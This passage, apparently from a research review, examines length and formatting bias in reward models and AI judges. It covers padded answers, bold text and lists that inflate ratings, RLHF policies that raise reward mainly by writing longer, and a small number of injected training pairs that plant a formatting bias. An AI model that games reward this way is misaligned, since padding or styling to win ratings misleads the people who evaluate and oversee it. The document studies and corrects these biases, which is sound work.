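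In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), assessors compared answers written from retrieved documents, a task closely related to summarisation. They favoured one system on 13 of 17 topics although it covered fewer of the required points. Their preference had no significant correlation with the difference in length (−0.15), but 17 topics are too few to rule out a modest effect. The preference reversed in a second batch, though not significantly.

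*Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing length itself. The researchers scaled up or down the hidden units that carry information about length in a model, then had people rate the resulting summaries. Longer versions scored higher for informativeness and slightly lower for conciseness. This supports the coverage explanation, although some of the material added in their case study was redundant detail from the source. An overall preference would therefore depend on how raters weigh the two qualities, much as it did for the Reddit raters.

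Longer summaries may also be less accurate. In *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025), summaries of 50 tokens were more factually consistent than longer ones, while overall ratings rose with length and peaked at 150 tokens. The study treats these ratings as evidence of human evaluators' preferences, but a language model produced them, so they can't confirm what people prefer. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), which also uses language models as judges, controls for length by keeping only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asking models for summaries of 100 words. Fixing the length in advance requires no assumption about how much each extra word is worth, but it prevents the study from finding which length readers want.

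Researchers still disagree about how reward should relate to length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a correction for length but leaves open whether human preference is independent of it, and gives summarisation as a task where people tend to rate detailed answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues warn that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content.

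*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) comes closest to repeating the 2020 adjustment, and its version has the same limitation. Summaries from its RLHF policy averaged 161 characters, against 132 for the SFT model, and raters preferred them 73% of the time. A regression on the length ratio estimated that this would fall to 61% if the lengths were equal. The lead over an even split thus shrank from 23 points to 11, so length accounted for about half of it, compared with a third of the gap over supervised learning in 2020.

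*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) had raters score summaries both with and without the source article, and both sets of scores correlated strongly with length. Raters therefore favoured longer summaries even when they couldn't check what was missing. A rater's score without the article also predicted that rater's score with it (a correlation of 0.40) better than other raters' scores did (0.19). This looks more like personal taste than careful checking of coverage, although even someone who hasn't read the source can see that a longer summary contains more.

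By contrast, *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022) found little connection between a summary's length and the votes it received. The difference in length between the two best systems' summaries correlated with the difference in their votes at only 0.17 on CNN articles and 0.02 on BBC articles.

The instructions given to raters may explain part of the variation. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a follow-up study, OpenAI asked raters to judge how well each summary used its length. Given summaries of 100 and 200 tokens, for example, they judged whether the first was better for 100 tokens than the second was for 200. Length had no significant effect on these quality ratings. The new instruction may not be the only reason, since books are very different from Reddit posts, but it addresses length bias before a reward model is trained on the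 raters' choices.

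## Length in question answering and dialogue

The 48-token limit on Reddit summaries restricted how much reward a policy could gain from length. Answers to open questions can be longer. When Singhal and colleagues trained policies for question answering and dialogue, average answer length rose by 27 to 130%. On one of their datasets, almost all of the gain in reward came from the extra length.

### Three datasets and who labelled them

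The first dataset, WebGPT, contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions. The second, Stack, takes technical questions from StackExchange websites and treats the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one. The researchers used 100,000 of these pairs. The third, RLCD, contains 40,000 pairs of answers in dialogues. A language model wrote both answers in each pair, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the label records which instruction produced which answer rather than a comparison of the two.

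Only WebGPT therefore contains judgements that raters made for this purpose. Upvotes also come from people, but they can reflect how early someone posted an answer or how many people saw it. In RLCD, any link between length and preference may come from the model that wrote the responses, since it may write less when told to be unhelpful. The study is good evidence about how reward models respond to an imbalance in length, whatever its source, but weaker evidence about what people like.

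All the policies started from LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Human raters | Upvotes | Synthetic procedure |
| Average answer before PPO | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average answer after PPO | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |

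### How much of the reward came from length

To get the shares in the table, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average score in each bucket before and after PPO. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. This average is the non-length reward gain, which is how much the score rose among answers of about the same length.

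Here is an invented case with two buckets and 100 answers at each stage.

| | Short answers | Long answers | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 80 answers, average score 0.0 | 20 answers, average score 1.0 | 0.20 |
| After PPO | 20 answers, average score 0.1 | 80 answers, average score 1.1 | 0.90 |

The overall score rises by 0.70, but by only 0.10 within each bucket. That 0.10 is the non-length gain, 14% of the total. The other 0.60 comes from writing long answers more often. On WebGPT, the actual total gain was 0.82 points and the non-length gain was 0.02.

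Stack has the highest share partly because its SFT model already wrote answers close to the length limit, which left little to gain by writing more. The researchers add that technical questions may depend more on features other than length.

The 2% for WebGPT is based on little data because answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few length buckets held enough of both. The researchers therefore repeated the runs with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT answers to an average of 120 tokens. The non-length share on WebGPT rose to 15%, but the total gain fell from 0.82 to 0.20. The non-length shares for Stack and RLCD were 57% and 19%.

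Like the 2020 adjustment for summaries, this method can't separate useful content from padding. If a policy learns to include a step that its explanations used to leave out, its answers move into a longer bucket and the method attributes the improvement to length.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues next removed the learned reward model and trained policies on a formula that only counts tokens:

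$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|.$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer and $L$ is the target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1 point, while answers of 78 or 234 tokens score half a point. The KL penalty stayed in place.

This crude reward did about as well as the learned one. On WebGPT, the policy trained on it beat the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. It beat the SFT model 59% of the time on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO.

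The judges in these comparisons were language models set up to imitate human annotators, and they may simply have favored longer answers. To test this, the researchers drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time against ordinary SFT answers, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. RLCD showed the same pattern. On Stack, the longest of eight won 57% of the time, almost as often as the trained policies.

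So on two datasets, training for length also changed other qualities of the answers. Without the KL penalty, these answers grew longer, to more than 160 tokens, and their win rates fell to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive filler is far from what the SFT model would write, so the penalty pushes the policy to reach its target length with description instead. If they are right, some of the extra length was useful content, even though the reward did not measure content.

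### How the reward model acquires the bias

Always choosing the longer answer matches the WebGPT preference labels only 55.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Yet among eight answers to the same question, the WebGPT reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The correlations were 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

A weak preference for longer answers can produce a strong correlation between length and reward if the reward model learns little else. A model that has learned only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time would score the longer answer $\ln(0.557/0.443)$, or about 0.23 points, above the shorter one. This gap is small, but the score depends only on length, so the correlation could be close to 1. It would fall if the model also learned to recognise better content. On WebGPT, the reward model agreed with the labels 61.5% of the time,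 only about 6 percentage points more than always choosing the longer answer would, so it had apparently learned little besides length.

To see how this happens, Singhal and colleagues followed each pair over five passes through the training data. They measured the margin by which the chosen answer outscored the rejected one, averaged over every pass but the first. Most pairs had an average margin close to zero, which means the model never learned to tell the two answers apart. They then grouped the pairs by average margin and checked how often the chosen answer was the longer one.

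In most pairs that the model got right by a wide margin, the longer answer was the preferred one. In the great majority of its confident mistakes, the shorter answer was preferred but the model scored the longer one higher. The researchers conclude that a small set of "easy" examples, in which length alone explains the preference, may dominate training. The pattern fits that explanation, but any model that relied on length would show it, whether or not those examples were the cause.

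A larger reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate. Changing the task had more effect. When the researchers trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO against it did not lengthen the answers. Refusals are short and usually harmless, so a reward model can easily learn to favour brevity in that task.

The correlation is also weaker in some later data. In *PIKA* (2025), a study of synthetic training data, reward scores and length had a correlation of 0.31 across 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The winning answer was the longest on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. *PIKA* concludes that length was not the main factor. However, its correlation pools answers to different prompts, and reward scores have no common baseline across prompts, so 0.31 is not directly comparable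 with the 0.55 to 0.72 above.

### What happened when researchers intervened

Four changes to the PPO stage had limited success in shortening answers: a stronger KL penalty, a rescaled reward, a length penalty, and leaving overlong answers out of the updates. On WebGPT, three of these reduced the average length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, and their policies won 45 to 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. But the length penalty kept the reward from improving at all on WebGPT and Stack, as did leaving out overlong answers on Stack and RLCD. Every successful run still produced longer answers than the SFT model.

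The researchers then changed how they trained the reward model. The table gives its accuracy, followed by the correlation of its scores with length.

| Training data for the reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced for length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Original plus mismatched answers | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
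| About half the pairs, selected by the first model's confidence | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

Balancing means discarding pairs until, for every difference in length, the longer answer is preferred in half of the remaining pairs. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation along with nearly all of the accuracy. On RLCD, the correlation barely moved, although length no longer predicted the labels. Length may have been associated with some other feature that still predicted them.

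Balancing worked on Stack. The policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203, and beat those of standard PPO 57% of the time. This is the most convincing improvement in the study, because any bias in the judge towards long answers would have lowered this win rate.

Each mismatched pair marks a rejected answer as better than a good answer to a different question, which trains the reward model to favor answers that are on topic. With 25% more data of this kind, accuracy held or rose slightly, and the correlation between reward and length fell on all three datasets. The trained policies won 58% of comparisons with standard PPO on Stack, but 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD.

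### Automated judges that also favour length

An automated judge that favors long answers will rate a policy trained to write them as improved. The evaluation therefore can't reveal a length bias that the judge shares with the reward model.

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 is biased toward longer answers. They first used one small model to generate 100 answers to each of three creative writing prompts, then asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. This alone doesn't establish a bias, since the longer answers may have been better. They therefore turned to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, where people had already chosen between two answers.

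People favoured longer answers in these data too, and GPT-4 went further. Saito and colleagues measured the difference with

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{people chose the shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{people chose the longer}).$$

A judge scores 0 if its mistakes are unrelated to length. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428, so GPT-4 disagreed with people about 33 percentage points more often when they preferred the shorter answer than when they preferred the longer one. The researchers warn that the formula doesn't account for the size of the difference in length. They also point out that a judge should sometimes consider length, unlike race or gender in other studies of bias.

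Rater errors can also inflate the measure. If the longer answer in a dataset is better 60% of the time and raters pick the worse answer a quarter of the time, they are wrong in 33% of cases when they choose the shorter answer and 18% when they choose the longer one. A judge that always identified the better answer would then score 0.15 on the measure. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 and the raters differ over length, but rater errors may account for part of the 0.328.

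Later comparisons also found that model judges tend to favour longer answers. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long-form answers, GPT-4o disagreed with people 419 times, and in 248 of these cases it chose a long answer over a concise one that people preferred. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, looked at pairs that people had called a tie. When a judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, with rates from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, but two smaller models favoured them slightly less.

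### The correction in length-controlled AlpacaEval

In AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also a version of GPT-4. The benchmark did not control for length at first, because people had shown similar biases in the data its designers analysed. Once it had a public leaderboard, models could rank higher by writing longer answers. The baseline model's ordinary answers score 50% by definition, but it won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

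Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices, in which the probability that model $m$ beats the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{|y_m| - |y_b|}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

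The first term is the difference in general strength between the two models. The middle term is the effect of length, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. Because the tanh function flattens out, each additional hundred words matters less than the hundred before. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, $\gamma_x$, which may affect one model more than the other. The researchers then set the length term to zero, as in the 2020 adjustment for Reddit summaries, but here each model has its own weight for length.

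The correction narrowed the range of the baseline model's win rate from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were about half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved up 20 places. The largest losses were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias.

Across 38 models, the benchmark's rank correlation with the human votes in Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena voters may also favour long answers, so the increase suggests only that GPT-4 favoured them more than the voters did. The increase could still be due to chance (p = 0.07).

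A regression that corrects for length can't determine how good a short answer would have been at full length. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the rest and about as long as the baseline's. The regression treated the losses as an effect of length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Constraining the length weight reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled score still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested, and argues that many questions have no well-defined expected length to correct towards.

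### The case that length carries information

As with summaries, a longer answer may win because it says more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) make this case in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* by splitting the quality of an answer into two parts. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. It usually rises with length, and they estimate it with a measure of entropy.

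The researchers tested the parts separately, with GPT-4 as both writer and judge, and found that its judgments depended on more than word count. An answer pasted three times was three times as long but had no new information, and it lost to the original more often than it won. So did answers filled with broad, unrelated details, even though their measured information was about the same. When the researchers asked for more or less detail without lowering desirability, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones. Answers averaging 708 words won 71% of comparisons with the benchmark's usual answers, but those averaging 913 words won 67%.

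Hu and colleagues also recruited 25 people who work on language models to compare GPT-4's answers with the AlpacaEval baseline.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People's win rate | GPT-4 judge | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The uncorrected judge matched human preferences much more closely, and Hu and colleagues treat the gap in the last column as a fault in the correction. But a figure adjusted to equal length should differ from the raw human preference whenever people care about length. The dispute is about whether the part of people's preference that comes from length should count. Hu and colleagues' experiment can't settle this, because it measures which answer people chose, not whether the extra detail was useful.

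They instead compare each answer with a reference of similar length, drawn from five sets that cover lengths up to 1,000 words in steps of 200. With this method, the judge came within about 1 point of the human win rates on the GPT-4 answers in the table. They also used it to re-examine DPO, which improved the Tülu 2 models by 4.7 to 8.3 points against the usual baseline and 3.2 to 7.0 points against references of similar length. Between two thirds and five sixths of the improvement therefore remained, far more than the 2% that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first measures wins with an automated judge and the second measures reward.

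Information mass is also only a rough measure of usefulness. Hu and colleagues describe a case in which one model, asked whether a tweet was offensive, replied with more than 500 words on context, language and potential harm. GPT-4 preferred that reply, while people preferred the shorter one. The long reply contained more information by the entropy measure, but a reader who wanted a verdict had little use for the extra information.

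### Telling useful detail from padding

A writer could lengthen the plain reply about pasta at 3,000 metres by repeating that cooler water cooks more slowly, or by adding that a pressure cooker raises the boiling point. A reward model should give no credit for the repetition but some for the added fact, at least if the cook might own a pressure cooker. Testing this takes two kinds of edit, one that adds words without adding facts and one that removes facts.

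In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five language models as judges on two sets of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other was cut off. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, but they differed on the padded pairs. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 40 points more often. GPT-4o was close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer slightly more often, but the sample was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

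A judge can thus be right to prefer a complete answer and still wrongly favour filler. Measuring only whether it prefers longer answers would not separate the two. Reward models also differ in how they treat wordiness. *One Bias After Another* found, in a maths test, that an older model rewards it and newer ones can penalise it.

Human choices need the same test, because otherwise nobody knows which preference a reward model ought to learn. The test could use the answers from *ConCISE* (2025), in which GPT-4o rewrote answers with filler and repetition while keeping every fact, and three people judged how concise the versions were. Asking people which version they would rather receive would show whether padding alone makes them choose an answer. Researchers could also remove passages and check whether readers can still complete their task.

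*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) estimates how much of language models' answers could be cut. Two of the researchers annotated 500 answers from ten models, span by span. They judged about 18% of the material irrelevant and another 5% conversational filler, which makes about a quarter of the text padding for any reader. A further 21% was additional information and 11.5% was explanation, and they thought a model could omit both where a concise answer is enough. Whether this third of the text is useful depends on the reader.

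How much detail a reader needs often depends on the question. Under the instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a human preference dataset, annotators rate verbosity relative to the prompt, so two answers of equal length can count as succinct for one question and verbose for another. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) uses only prompts for which a short answer is ideal, so any text beyond the minimum is redundant. A reward model with a legitimate preference for length should favor longer answers to requests for explanation but not to prompts like these.

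In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people in PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. Of the twelve text features they measured, length had the strongest link with ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after controlling for the other features and the model that wrote the answer. The difference was only 1.8 points when people compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation. People also rated longer answers as more factual and informative, although the study didn't check whether they were.

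Some of this preference was deliberate. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even in later conversations. For people who want detail, a reward for length partly reflects what they asked for. But a reward model that takes only the question and answer as input applies the same reward for length to everyone, including people who asked for shorter answers.

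## Lists, bold text, links and emojis

Reward models can also prefer an answer for its formatting when the words are the same. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested seven automatic judges on pairs of answers that were identical except that one had its bold text made plain. Four of the seven preferred the bold version at least 95% of the time.

### Votes and matched pairs

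Zhang and colleagues studied seven patterns: length, lists, bold text, emojis, exclamation marks, links, and an affirmative opening such as "Sure". They first looked for these in existing comparisons, including 49,865 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. The answers voters preferred averaged 192 words, and the rejected ones averaged 160. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of preferred answers and 15.8% of rejected ones. The researchers conclude that people favour length, lists, bold text, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4 favours these more strongly, and it also favours emojis and links, which people don't.

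The votes are weak evidence about layout, because the two answers usually came from different models, and a model that writes better content may also use more bold text. One of the paper's examples has the same problem. Asked for five countries that start with S, one model gave a numbered list that opened with "Sure", and another gave the names on a single line. The list won, but it was also longer and friendlier.

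In a more controlled test, Zhang and colleagues generated answers to Arena prompts with seven open models. For each pattern, they took answers that contained it and made copies without it, which gave 200 matched pairs. An unbiased judge should choose each version about half the time. The table shows how often each judge preferred the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half a win.

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
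|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 71% or 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic (writes a verdict) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75% | 85% |
| Pairwise model (compares two answers) | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM (scores several qualities) | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX (Bradley-Terry reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
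| OffsetBias (FsfairX, retrained against other biases) | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr (implicit reward from DPO) | 37.5% | 50% or 82% | 26.5% | 72% | 58% | 21% |

Two cells have two values each because the paper's main table and appendix disagree. With 200 pairs, a win rate between about 43% and 57% could be due to chance. Human raters did not judge these pairs, so there is no human win rate to compare with GPT-4's 89.5%.

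The judges did not consistently prefer added formatting. Six of the seven preferred bold text, but FsfairX scored the version with emojis lower in 85% of pairs, and ArmoRM usually scored the version with links lower. Penalizing a harmless emoji is also a formatting bias, and a policy trained on such a score would learn to avoid emojis. OffsetBias suggests that correcting some biases can strengthen others. It is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several known biases, but not formatting bias, and its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

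A win rate also doesn't measure the size of the preference. GPT-4 can declare a tie, and did so in 19% of the bold pairs and 53% of the list pairs. A reward model gives each answer a decimal score and almost never ties, so ArmoRM's 98% for bold text could come from a bonus of half a point or a hundredth of a point. As with length, the size of the bonus matters little in best-of-N sampling when the answers are otherwise equal, but it matters a great deal in reinforcement learning.

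The bonus for formatting can outweigh content. In one case, GPT-4 compared two correct calculations of the shadow cast by a 60-metre building. It preferred the slightly more rigorous one, but switched to the other when the researchers put that one's labels in bold. They give only two such cases, so it is unclear how often this happens. People can also overlook content. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers, and the judges sometimes penalised factual errors less than brevity or bad grammar.

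### A bias from 500 pairs

To see how much biased data it takes to produce such a preference, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on altered data. They started from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers scored by GPT-4, and kept 71,600 pairs whose scores differed by more than one point. They removed the examples containing the pattern under study, then added matched pairs in which the formatted version was always marked as better. The numbers of added pairs below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

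| Added pairs | Share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.5% | 51% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

A hundred pairs were enough to give the reward model a clear preference for lists, and 500 gave it a strong one for bold text. (The share may be somewhat understated. If the 71,600 pairs were counted before the deletion, and the deletion removed 57% of them as it did in a later experiment, 500 pairs would be about 1.6% of what was left.)

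The logistic regression behind the reward model helps explain why so few pairs suffice. After the deletion, the remaining pairs contain no information about whether bold text is good or bad, so the added pairs alone determine its weight. The bold version wins every added pair, so a larger weight always lowers the loss, and the weight keeps growing until training stops. A few hundred pairs in which the plain version won would have limited its growth. The experiment therefore measures how easily a reward model learns a bias that nothing in the data contradicts, and it doesn't show that 500 bad pairs would spoil an ordinary dataset.

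The reward model learned the bias even from ordinary data. When the researchers left the formatted answers in, apparently without adding any pairs of their own, it preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. They had described UltraFeedback as less biased than their other datasets because GPT-4 scored each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Small differences in how often preferred and rejected answers use a pattern evidently don't predict well what a reward model will learn from them.

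Deleting every pair with bold text or lists brought both preferences back to about 50% but discarded more than half of the data. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models choose the better of two answers, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 92.2% on ordinary chat questions and from 71.4% to 64.4% on hard ones. A correction applied during training removed most of the bias with much smaller losses.

### How policies used it

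Zhang and colleagues next used the altered reward models to select answers and to train models. Best-of-N selection had a moderate effect. Under the reward model with both biases, the share of selected answers containing bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of draws increased, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are far smaller than the jump from 50% to 94% in the earlier calculation for length, where the two versions were equally good and nothing else affected the score. Here the answers also differed in content, and selection can't add bold text when every draw for a prompt is plain.

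Training had a larger effect. The researchers started with an SFT model that almost never used bold text and trained it against the same reward model with offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO, using 60,000 prompts. Offline DPO used all the prompts at once. Iterative DPO used them in three rounds of 20,000, and in each round the current policy wrote new answers for the reward model to rank.

| | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | School maths (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) |
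|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% | 64.0% |

Iterative DPO goes further than offline DPO partly because each round also replaces the reference model with the latest policy. The KL penalty then charges only for the distance moved since the last round. If a feature raises the reward by $\Delta r$, the odds of using it after $k$ complete rounds are, in the ideal case,

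$$\text{odds}_k = \text{odds}_0 \cdot e^{k\,\Delta r/\beta}.$$

In the experiment, offline DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 12. Iterative DPO multiplied them by about 99, raising the share of answers with bold text from one in 270 to more than a quarter. After one round, the iterative policy was already about as biased as the offline one, so the last two rounds together multiplied the odds by only about 8. This growth was slower than the formula predicts.

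AlpacaEval scores tripled over the same three rounds, while the maths score rose by less than 4 points and the coding score fell slightly. AlpacaEval corrects for length but not for bold text or lists, and its judge is a version of GPT-4, which tends to favour both. Some of the gain may be real, since maths and coding tests don't measure how well a model explains things, but the benchmark can't show how much.

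Formatting bias also appeared without the injected pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured a model from an earlier project that started from the same SFT model and used iterative DPO with a different reward model. It used bold text in 41.5% of its answers.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Layout also affects rankings based on human votes. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control" for Chatbot Arena, which the organisation then ran. The ordinary ranking fits a strength $\theta$ for each model with the Bradley-Terry formula. Style control adds terms for four features, namely the number of tokens, headings, lists and bold passages:

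$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_{j=1}^{4} \gamma_j z_j\Big), \qquad z_j = \text{normalised}\left(\frac{f_{j,A} - f_{j,B}}{f_{j,A} + f_{j,B}}\right).$$

Here $f_{j,A}$ is the count of feature $j$ in model A's answer. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so 20 extra tokens matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The weights $\gamma$ are the same for all models, whereas length-controlled AlpacaEval gives each model its own weight for length.

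| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If "normalised" means measured in standard deviations, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between equally strong models, and one with one standard deviation more list formatting would win 51%. Length was also the strongest of the twelve features that Chen and colleagues examined in PRISM's human ratings.

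The changes in rank were considerable.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Models share a rank when the votes don't show a clear difference between them, and many scores were close together, so a small adjustment could move a model several places. On the prompts classed as hard, controlling for style moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first and GPT-4o-mini from fourth to eleventh. LMSYS had begun by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and style partly explains this. It is less clear whether the new order better reflects how useful the models are.

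### Separating layout from length

In the Arena regression, the weight on lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 once length is included. Lists and headings tend to appear in longer answers, so a regression without length credits them with some of its effect. In a linear regression the relation is exact, and here it holds approximately:

$$\gamma_{\text{list}}^{\text{without length}} \approx \gamma_{\text{list}} + \gamma_{\text{length}}\, d,$$

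where $d$ is how much longer an answer tends to be, in standard deviations, when it has one standard deviation more list formatting and the other formatting is unchanged. With the Arena's weights, $0.111 \approx 0.031 + 0.249\,d$ gives a $d$ of about 0.32.

Adding length to the regression doesn't settle whether readers like the length or the formatting. Suppose a model writes longer answers because it breaks a topic into headed parts and then fills in each one. The headings caused the extra words, but the regression counts the whole effect of those words under length. The small weights on formatting estimate what it adds at a given length, leaving out any effect it has by making answers longer.

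Researchers can hold length fixed by writing a short and a long version of the same reply, each with and without formatting, and asking people to compare the formatted and plain versions at each length. They should count length in visible words, because the asterisks and hash signs that produce bold text and headings add tokens but nothing to read. Bold text is easy to test this way, but lists are harder because turning sentences into bullet points usually changes the wording. The formatted pasta reply, for example, has almost as many words as the plain one but has lost the "so" that showed why the pasta needs longer. Links are harder still, because removing one can remove the reader's only way to check a claim, so a judge that prefers the version with the link may be right.

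Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows how a regression on votes can be misleading. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a leaderboard on which people compare answers during their own conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The company's regression includes length, the amount of formatting, and the time each answer took to load. All three had positive weights, so slower answers did better. People are unlikely to enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that they may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that the regression may omit something associated with both slowness and quality. Lists could also appear to win votes because of an omitted factor.

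### When formatting helps

Numbered steps help a cook find her place, and a table makes it easier to compare three phones. A reward model should score answers formatted this way higher than the same content in one dense paragraph. The definition of formatting bias excludes this benefit, but a regression on votes can't separate the benefit from the bias. Style control therefore subtracts any advantage lists gain from being easier to use, along with any they gain from looking impressive. LMSYS acknowledges a similar problem with length, since working through a reasoning question step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be correct.

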